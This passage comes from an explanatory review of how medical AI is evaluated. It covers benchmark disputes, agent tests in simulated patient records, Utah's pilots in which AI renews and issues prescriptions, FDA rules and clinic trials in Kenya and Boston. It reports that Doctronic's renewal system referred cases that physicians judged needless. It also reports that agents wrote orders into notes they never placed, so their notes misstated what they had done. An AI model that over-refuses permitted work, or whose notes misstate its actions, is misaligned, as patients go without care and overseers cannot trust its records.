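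Small choices in the test set-up also affect scores. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for a company that sells a competing system, found that 115 of the 525 tasks include a follow-up question. A commonly used test program gives the model only the last message, so the model may receive a request for "a table" without the question that says what the table is about. Giving their system the whole conversation raised its score from 52.2 to 58.5. That 6.3-point gain is larger than the gap between GPT-5.4 (48.1) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.8) in OpenAI's results.

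### How vendors used the results

*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's June announcement of its new free model, relied partly on HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI had built itself.

In a press release of 20 July, OpenEvidence (2026) promoted a different part of NOHARM, the arm of the randomized study in which physicians could use any resource, and advised readers to take the benchmark results "with a grain of salt". It announced that physicians chose its product over "every other AI chatbot combined". Physicians in that arm used OpenEvidence for 22.3% of the 202 responses (45) and other external AI tools for 19.8% (40). The word "external" suggests that the second figure excludes the GPT-5.4 chat window that the study provided. The researchers also did not randomize which tool physicians used, so the figures measure popularity, not quality.

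By September, OpenEvidence was promoting benchmark scores itself. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that the company advertised first place for its new Darwin model on benchmarks including MedQA, HealthBench Professional and NOHARM. Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly, only two more than Claude Fable 5. OpenEvidence had called MedQA contaminated in its dispute with the NYU team. The company also said that such tests leave out the physician, and that an answer is good if it helps a physician make a better decision.

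Doximity, which runs a competing clinical tool, advertised the NOHARM ranking in October. In *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, Phull (2026), the company's chief medical officer, wrote that Doximity's tool had outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and took the result as support for building AI specifically for medicine. NOHARM does support that conclusion for written management plans, but it didn't test the drug look-ups and other short questions that doctors also use these products for.

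## From advice to action: agents in patient records and prescribing pilots

The products in the previous section answer a question and leave the next step to the doctor. An agent is a language model that takes steps itself, such as searching a patient's record or placing an order. When a cardiologist asks a chatbot how to treat the man with chest pain and mentions his sildenafil, the chatbot only has to take the drug into account. An agent must first find it in the record, where the only mention may be in a clinic note from last year. If the agent checks only the list of current prescriptions, it will find no reason to avoid ordering nitroglycerin.

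If an agent misses the sildenafil, it writes a plan that doesn't account for the drug, places an order based on that plan, and writes a note justifying the order. The doctor who approves it sees only a routine-looking order and a note that supports it. Nothing on the screen shows which searches the agent didn't run.

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models by what they are allowed to do and matches each level with the qualities an evaluator should test.

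| Level | What the system may do | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Explain medical facts without personal advice | Say what an MRI is | Accuracy, completeness, readability |
| L1 | Extract and combine information | List the medicines in a discharge note | Whether the output matches its sources and leaves nothing out |
| L2 | Recommend, but not act | Say whether an MRI suits this patient | Reasoning, and whether confidence matches accuracy |
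| L3 | Prepare actions for a person to approve | Draft the MRI order and queue it for sign-off | Safe use of tools, and a record that others can audit |

Unsolved problems at each level carry over to the levels above it. An incomplete summary is an L1 error, but when an agent makes it, it can lead to a dangerous order. At L3, the highest level on the scale, a person still approves every action. Utah's prescribing pilots, described below, are designed to let AI act without a person approving every action.

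### PhysicianBench: 100 long tasks

*MedAgentBench* (2025), an early test of agents, has 300 clinician-written tasks in ten categories and a simulated record system with 100 patient profiles. Most tasks require a single operation, such as looking up one laboratory value or placing one order. Twelve models, mostly from 2024, did moderately well, but their results varied considerably between categories.

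Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) built *PhysicianBench* to test whole pieces of work. They adapted 100 tasks from electronic consultations at Stanford, the same kind of source that NOHARM used. The agent gets an instruction, a patient's record and 14 tools. Nine tools search the record, four create something in it (a prescription, an order for a test or referral, an appointment or a message), and one saves documents. A task takes about 27 tool calls on average.

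The tasks contain 670 checkpoints. Some test whether the agent found the relevant data, and others test its reasoning, orders or written notes. For many orders, a program searches the record afterwards for a prescription with the right drug, dose and frequency, so an agent gets no credit for merely describing one. Language models grade most of the reasoning and the notes. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint in it.

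Liu and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. For five of these models, the table shows the share of attempts that completed the task and the share of tasks completed in all three runs.

| Model | All tasks | Diagnosis and interpretation | Prescribing | Treatment planning | Work-up and risk assessment | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 46.2% | 41.0% | 40.7% | 54.9% | 28% |
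| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 43.6% | 28.2% | 21.0% | 38.2% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 41.0% | 26.9% | 22.2% | 32.4% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 35.9% | 26.9% | 23.5% | 28.4% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.8% | 27.5% | 6% |

GPT-5.5 completed 18 of 39 diagnosis attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 17, but GPT-5.5 completed about twice as many treatment-planning attempts (33 of 81 against 17).

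As in Rao and colleagues' test of diagnosis, the strict scoring makes the models look worse than they are. A task has 6.7 checkpoints on average, so an agent with an 89% chance of passing each one, independent of the others, would complete only about 46% of tasks. Liu and colleagues also didn't give the tasks to physicians, who would presumably miss some checkpoints too. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher.

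The test is easier than real work in other respects, because its instructions list the steps the agent has to take. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which physicians leave part of their request unstated and simulated patients give ambiguous answers. Even the strongest models were far from reliable on this benchmark.

### What the agents got wrong

On average, 50.4% of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, 18.8% orders, 18.4% notes and 12.4% finding data. These are shares of failures rather than failure rates, so reasoning may have the largest share partly because more checkpoints test it.

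Liu and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They seldom reached a wrong conclusion. More often, the agent was broadly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Omissions were also the main problem in NOHARM.

When the agents failed at placing orders, they had usually written the correct action in the note but never created the order. A chatbot that only gives advice cannot make this error, because everyone knows that it only makes suggestions. If an agent's note mentions an urgent referral, the doctor who reads it will probably assume that the referral exists, and the patient will wait for an appointment that nobody has requested.

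Claude Opus 4.6 made both kinds of error in one run. The patient was a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little cortisol because steroid eye drops and opioids had suppressed the signal from her pituitary gland. The record listed the condition only as "unspecified", so the agent had to work out the cause. It found her diagnoses, medicines and test results, saw a high level of the hormone renin, and concluded that she had Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands themselves fail. It therefore recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces the hormone aldosterone. Her body still made aldosterone, according to a test result the agent had already retrieved, so the drug could have raised her blood pressure and lowered her potassium for no benefit. The agent also planned an urgent cardiology referral but never ordered it, and it repeated the wrong diagnosis in the final note.

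### Errors over 27 steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one step makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it gets all 27 steps right is

0.98²⁷ ≈ 0.58

The agent gets only 2% of its steps wrong, but it would make at least one error in 42% of tasks. If it got 1% of steps wrong, it would make an error in 24% of tasks. To bring that down to 5%, it could make only about one error in every 500 steps.

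The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. With the same 98% average, the share of error-free tasks could be anywhere from 46% to 98%. It would be lowest if no task contained more than one error, because 27 steps with a 2% error rate would then spoil 54% of tasks, and highest if 2% of tasks went wrong at every step and the rest had no errors. Real errors probably cluster to some extent, as they did for the woman with the adrenal condition. Clustering leaves more tasks free of errors, but the tasks that fail then contain several.

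The formula also assumes that an agent can't correct itself. But an agent whose first search finds nothing can try another, so an extra step may repair an error as well as cause one. GPT-5.5 made 41.9 tool calls per task and did better than Claude Opus 4.7, which made only 16.2. Liu and colleagues think that GPT-5.5's deeper searches kept its answers closer to the data. More searching is not enough on its own, though, since Kimi-K2.6 made 42.4 calls per task and completed only 17.0% of tasks.

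Repeated runs of the same task are not independent either. If all tasks were equally hard and each run were independent, GPT-5.5 would succeed three times in a row on 0.463³, or about 10% of tasks. It did so on 28%. The agent therefore handles some tasks fairly reliably and others almost never, so rerunning it would fix fewer failures than if runs were independent. A hospital that could identify the reliable tasks in advance could give the agent only those.

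### Utah's permission to renew prescriptions

Utah lets AI systems prescribe, but only for tasks the state has specified. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of certain state rules for a company that wants to try something current law does not allow. In October 2025 it agreed to do this for Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The pilot started in January 2026, according to TechTarget.

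The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's system to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug or change a dose. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If everything fits the guidelines, the system sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the case to a physician.

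The list of about 190 drugs that Doctronic can renew includes both nitroglycerin and sildenafil. A man prescribed them by two different doctors could ask Doctronic to renew each one. The interaction check should prevent this, but only if he mentions the other drug or the pharmacy record contains it.

In October 2026, Utah added pilots for acne prescriptions, further refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, is the first in which the AI issues new prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review, much like Doctronic's but with smaller numbers.

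| Physician review | Doctronic: renewals of about 190 drugs | Nolla Health: new prescriptions for acne |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Of every decision, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Of a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |

Nolla's system has a harder task than renewing a prescription, because no clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. It has to distinguish acne from conditions such as rosacea. But Nolla may prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which excludes isotretinoin capsules, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The state has in effect accepted more kinds of possible error in exchange for a lower limit on the harm most of them can do.

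The early stages can catch common errors but not rare ones. If physicians found no dangerous prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would write none for 100 patients about 5% of the time. If they found none among 250 patients, the true rate could still be about 1.2%.

### The evidence for the renewal pilot

Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on a study, co-authored by the company's two founders, of 500 urgent-care video visits. The system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2%. The plans must have agreed in nearly all the cases where the diagnoses differed, so either the illnesses were mild or the definition of agreement was generous.

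The study also tested a different task from prescription renewal. An urgent-care doctor works out what is wrong today and how to treat it, while someone renewing a blood pressure drug has to check whether anything has changed since a doctor chose it. For example, the patient's kidney function may have declined without symptoms. Good results on sore throats and urinary infections are weak evidence that the system would notice this.

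Several Utah clinicians and pharmacists reviewed the drug list before the launch and had some riskier drugs removed. The agreement also lists benchmarks for the company to report, including how often physicians agree with the system, but these benchmarks include no pass mark for moving to the next phase.

Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but not the patient's blood tests, blood pressure or diagnoses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to a full medical record, but decided that Doctronic should only encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician by video (*Policy Memorandum*, 6 May 2026). By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and requiring full records could exclude the people the pilot is most likely to help. The Office also noted that pharmacists, telehealth companies and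 busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little information.

These arguments are reasonable, although the Office conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness. Its other argument, that the list already left out the drugs for which a full record would matter most, was weaker. All three of the following drugs were on the list, but the same memo calls for current laboratory values before the system renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The memo also calls for the removal of flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, four months after the pilot began.

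### Early results and criticism

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every case. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate.

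The 91% figure is better because second physicians saw only the cases that the first had not approved, so they could only raise the total. They would probably have objected to some of the approved renewals if they had checked those too.

Both figures share a larger weakness, because the physicians judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the system never asked about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a drug, the case still looked complete and the physician agreed. The comparison therefore tests the renewal decision much more than the fact-finding, which becomes harder when a system acts alone. As an independent check, a clinician could interview some of the same patients from scratch.

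The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it approved every case that physicians thought it had referred needlessly, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. The 91% agreement rate doesn't apply to these extra renewals, which would be borderline cases that the system had declined to approve.

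About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic analysed the cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed and rated them as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

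In April, the Utah Medical Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. It wrote that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician reviewed every renewal in phase one. This answers the objection for the first 250 patients, but the board was concerned about what happens when that review ends. The American College of Physicians (ACP) added that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe for independent use.

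The later pilots reflect some of this criticism. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that people outside the companies will assess them. Doctronic's terms of service had denied liability for malpractice, and the May memo called for removing that clause. Utah's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), bans such clauses from the start. All three new pilots could still end with the AI working without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*.

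### How federal rules divide up the same model

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law also technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised on 6 January 2026, interprets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. Software that meets all four is not a medical device. The first excludes software that analyses medical images or signals (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). The second and third require the software to work with medical information, such as patient data and clinical references, and to support a health professional's decision. The fourth requires that the professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they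 need not "rely primarily" on it (quoted in Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

Under its revised guidance, the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that gives a professional a single diagnosis or treatment instead of several options, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote innovation in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

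Under these criteria, a general model's status can change from one message to the next.

| Request to the same model | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A GP asks which blood pressure drug suits a patient, and can check the sources | Not a device | A professional can review the basis |
| The man with chest pain asks whether to call an ambulance | Device function | The user is a patient, and the decision is urgent |
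| An emergency doctor uploads the man's ECG | Device function | The software analyses a signal |
| An agent sends a prescription that nobody has approved | Device function | No professional reviews the basis |

The FDA can't classify every message, so regulation depends largely on what the developer says the product is for. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* stresses that intended use and marketing still affect whether the FDA oversees software. A company that sells a general assistant and makes no medical claims may therefore avoid rules that would apply to a small firm's chest-pain app, even if far more patients ask the assistant about chest pain.

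The requirement for independent review is also hard to apply to language models. A model can always write a plausible explanation, but the explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. An agent's recommendation also depends on which searches it ran and which it skipped. To review it properly, a doctor would have to go through the record again, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

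### More tests or fewer permitted tasks

A developer can respond to untested tasks by testing a broad system on more of them, or by limiting the system to tested tasks. The first option keeps the system useful for almost anything, and a large company could easily afford basic coverage. PhysicianBench's reviewers spent about 20 minutes on a task in each round, and tasks needed at least two rounds on average, so reviewing 100 cases takes about 67 hours. Reviewing 100 cases for each of MedHELM's 121 tasks would take roughly 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work for one physician.

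Testing each task for rare errors takes a lot of time. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 cases with no severe errors, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At the same 40 minutes per case, 121 tasks would take 242,000 hours, or 121 years of full-time work. Developers can reuse the cases for each new model until the cases leak into training data. But no list of tasks will include everything users ask of a general system.

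Limiting the system makes the testing manageable, but patients lose some of the benefit. Doctronic's system can detect a dose that looks wrong but can't correct it. Patients who need an injectable drug, a controlled drug or a new prescription still have to find a doctor. The Utah office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. If that is right, keeping a safe system too narrow also leads to preventable deaths, though how many is uncertain because renewals address only part of the problem.

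A narrow permission can also contain several tasks. Suppose a man asks Doctronic to renew his nitroglycerin and mentions that he has needed it four times this week instead of once a month. This may signal an impending heart attack, so the right response is to send him to hospital. The system is permitted only to renew prescriptions, but it has to triage patients to do that safely. An evaluation that counted only correct approvals and refusals would score the system as correct if it refused the renewal and told him that a physician would be in touch tomorrow.

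Permissions also tend to grow. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable drugs, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Each added drug brings its own side effects, interactions and reasons to refuse, so safety results for the original list of drugs would only partly apply.

A hospital can set different limits on reading and acting. It could let an agent search records and draft plans for any task, with a clinician approving each order, and let the agent act alone only on tasks where it has passed a test of the whole process, including the fact-finding. This would keep most of a general model's usefulness, but the clinician would have to check the drafts properly, which becomes difficult after the first few hundred good ones.

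## Studies in working clinics

In a working clinic, patients and staff decide which tasks a language model gets, so researchers may see tasks they would not have included in a benchmark. Such studies are still rare. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies up to late 2025, only 19 of which were randomized trials with real-world data.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 private outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its patient records.

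Three of the published studies evaluate versions of the same tool, although they are easy to mistake for evaluations of separate programmes. All three used GPT-4o, but the safety review in sixteen clinics covers an earlier version of the tool than the other two studies. Sivanathan and colleagues describe that review as prospective, but its reviewers worked from old records.

| | Safety review | 2025 rollout | Randomized trial |
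|---|---|---|---|
| Period | July to September 2024 | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Clinics | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Version | First: clinician clicks a button | Second: runs automatically | Second: runs automatically |
| Size | 1,469 records | 39,849 visits; physicians reviewed 5,666 | 9,347 patients |
| Comparison group | None | Clinicians without the tool | Clinicians without the tool |
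| Main measure | Quality and safety of the advice | Errors in the visit record | Treatment failure within 14 days |

Clinicians using the first version could request a detailed consultation, a one-paragraph summary, a management plan, or feedback on their notes. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, counted 75,519 requests over eight months. Of these, 61% were for the summary, 23% for the management plan, 15% for the detailed consultation and 0.3% for feedback on notes. Penda had added the summary because clinicians found the detailed answers too long for a busy clinic.

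The safety review tested only the detailed consultation, which made up about 15% of requests. The more popular options carry different risks. A single paragraph is more likely to leave something out. The management plan starts from the clinician's diagnosis, so if that diagnosis is wrong, the model may well write a good plan for the wrong disease.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians rated the model's 1,469 responses. The panel judged that 1,455 (99%) matched local guidelines but that 115 (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Only 14 responses did not match the guidelines, so at least 101 (88%) of the 115 potentially harmful ones did, and an evaluator who checked only agreement with guidelines would have missed them.

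A response can mostly follow the guidelines and still contain one dangerous item, or recommend the standard drug for a condition the patient doesn't have. The most common problems were recommending unsuitable medicines (54 cases) and missing a critical possible diagnosis (37). One response with a major gap in reasoning did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with lower right abdominal pain, which can be a sign of ectopic pregnancy.

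Clinicians' final notes fully or partly reflected the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). Agweyu and colleagues estimate that clinicians acted on 22% of the helpful advice, and conclude that they were much more likely to follow harmful advice. That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers audited the 37 most serious cases and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "adopt" such advice without changing the plan, whereas following helpful advice usually meant changing it.

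The panel found safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' own notes, written before the model gave any advice. The model helped reduce the risk in 118 cases. In another 362, it gave helpful guidance but the clinician kept to the risky plan. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the model's advice, but the review had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better overall.

### Fewer errors in the records, no clear change for patients

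The second version runs automatically, without a button, whenever a clinician finishes a main part of the record, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. The software therefore determines the tasks, and it checks the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment at every visit, including those where an overconfident clinician would not have asked for help.

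*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the rollout. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups in its flow chart add up to 39,579. The researchers left out telemedicine, dental visits, routine baby checks and a blood pressure programme, so they did not measure most long-term management of high blood pressure.

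A panel of 108 physicians reviewed a random sample of records without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14. Together, these figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, which is a useful improvement but still about half of all visits.

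Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, and reviewers could give credit only for what clinicians had written down. Better notes probably don't explain all of the improvement, because reviewers also found fewer unsuitable medicines.

The effect also depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and told each clinician how their response to red alerts compared with their peers'. A clinic that installed the same software without this effort might see little benefit.

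Reviewers found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the last treatment signal was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The signal distinguishes better visits from worse ones, but a clinician who took green to mean the treatment was correct would often be wrong.

Patients reported no clear difference in recovery. In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better. Whether patients seek care elsewhere may also be a poor guide to safety. Those who had received unsuitable medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only suitable ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they expected.

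Staff filed 12 safety reports, two of them about deaths, one in each group. In the group without AI Consult, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died. The tool was running silently and had produced several red alerts that nobody could see. In the group with AI Consult, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen.

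Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm, but this finding does not cover omissions. In three reports from the AI group, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative. One of these involved a medicine that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy.

The randomized trial gives better evidence about patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the second version of the tool. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

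After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly lower without it. The raw and adjusted results probably differ because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without. The adjusted results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

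The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a small benefit or a rare harm. It would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions. The officers with AI Consult did write better diagnoses and treatment plans, according to a review of 2,000 visits. Unlike the clinicians in the rollout, they received no extra incentives to use it, and this may have weakened any effect on patients.

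The University of Birmingham's announcement of the trial, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, makes a stronger claim about safety than the paper does. In the announcement, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says the study shows that AI "can be integrated safely into real clinical workflows". The paper reports no sign of harm from the tool, but warns against reading the lack of a difference between the groups as proof that they were equally safe.

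The trial's experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate in 42 of them (4.2%) and the clinician's response unjustified in 716. The review covered only red alerts, so reviewers would also have to sample green signals to find dangers the tool missed.

### Google's system in a Boston clinic

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google system that interviews patients by text. Earlier tests used patient actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. One hundred patients completed a conversation up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 of them saw their clinician. AMIE asked about the problem, suggested possible diagnoses and, if the patient wanted, mentioned next steps to discuss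 at the appointment. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

The researchers tried to exclude pregnant patients and mental health complaints, but two of the 114 people who started a conversation turned out to need help with one or the other, because the reason for the visit in their records was not what they wanted to discuss. The researchers could drop these patients from the study, but a clinic that used AMIE routinely would have to deal with them.

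A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen and had to stop it if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else, if the AI caused significant distress, if the conversation might lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. No physician needed to stop a conversation.

None of the 98 conversations with AMIE was stopped. By the same calculation as for Utah's acne pilot, this excludes, at 95% confidence, only a true rate of stops above about 3% (0.97⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05). A service with 10,000 conversations a month could still have up to about 300 that warranted a stop. The limit is weaker for a single version of AMIE, because Google replaced the underlying model with a faster one after 50 conversations. Having no stops in 50 conversations excludes only a rate above about 6%.

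Supervisors stepped in three times without ending the conversation. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation had not yet happened. The first two interventions concerned triage. The possible emergency turned out not to be one, but the system would not have ruled it out without the supervisor. If all three interventions count as failures, the observed failure rate is 3%, and the true rate could be as high as 8.5%.

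To check AMIE's diagnoses, physicians reviewed each patient's record eight weeks later and decided on the most reasonable final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included that diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients. It was in the top three for 73 patients and first for 55.

These figures may be slightly too high. In 52 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the reviewers relied largely on the clinicians' judgment. Most of the clinicians who answered a survey had read AMIE's list before the appointment, and the list may have influenced them. AMIE's list matched the final diagnosis somewhat better in those 52 cases, but illnesses that need no tests may also be easier to diagnose.

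The study had no comparison group of patients who went to their appointments without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE led to faster, better or safer care. Brodeur and colleagues did have reviewers compare AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with the clinicians', without knowing which were which. The reviewers' ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

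The clinicians in that comparison had AMIE's transcript, so their opinions were not independent of AMIE's. They also had the patient's record and a chance to examine the patient, while AMIE had only the conversation. Patients and clinicians never saw AMIE's management plans, so the study did not test the effects of following them.

Everyone in the AMIE study already had an appointment, and clinic staff had established that none of them needed emergency care. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) write in Google's announcement, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, that such systems could greatly increase access to medical expertise. For someone who can't get an appointment, AMIE would also have to decide how urgent the problem is. No patient went on to emergency care, so the study provides no evidence about whether AMIE would send the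 right people there.

### Predicting which answers clinicians will reject

Many hospitals won't have a physician to watch every conversation, so they may rely on users' feedback. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a language model built into the patient records system of an American academic hospital. Clinicians could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer, and the researchers counted a thumbs-down as a rejection.

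Staff used the system 74,729 times between September 2025 and April 2026 but rated only 1.6% of the answers. The researchers kept only the first question in each conversation and removed incomplete entries, which left 878 rated questions. Resident doctors used the system often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it more. The tasks in the study therefore differ somewhat from those in actual use, and the study includes no follow-up questions.

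Unell and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to predict whether an answer would be rejected before the system had written it. The predictor used the wording of the question, the clinician's profession and department, and which of two language models would answer. Each week, they tested it on new questions and then added those questions to its training data. This is a fair test because the predictor never had access to future ratings.

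The predictor had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.719. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen rejected answer than to a randomly chosen accepted one, so guessing scores 0.5. The predictor scored about 0.62 when it had only the wording of the question, so adding information about who was asking improved it considerably.

The predictions were of limited use. When the researchers chose a cut-off to maximise overall accuracy, the predictor was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for assuming that clinicians would accept every answer. The results at other cut-offs, for the 427 questions in the test period, show the trade-off.

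| Setting | Questions flagged | Rejections caught, of 168 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| Balanced | 263 | 138 | 125 |
| Lenient | 415 | 167 | 248 |

With the strict setting, the hospital could withhold a few answers that users would very probably dislike, but it would miss 87% of the rejections. The lenient setting catches nearly all rejections but flags 97% of questions, so clinicians would soon learn to ignore the warning.

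Even a perfect prediction of which answers users will reject would not show which answers are safe. Unell and colleagues treat rejection as a rough sign that an answer was not useful, and they note that users may reject a correct answer for its style or lack of detail. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician complained that a summary left out the patient's pacemaker, earlier stents and admission for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood.

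The nurse practitioners may have asked easier questions or needed less detail. They may also have missed omissions that a cardiologist would have noticed. In that case, a hospital that used predicted rejections to decide which answers to check would least often check those given to nurse practitioners, even though they had the most to gain from a check. The predictor also does not use the answer itself, so it would give the same score to a correct summary and a dangerous one.

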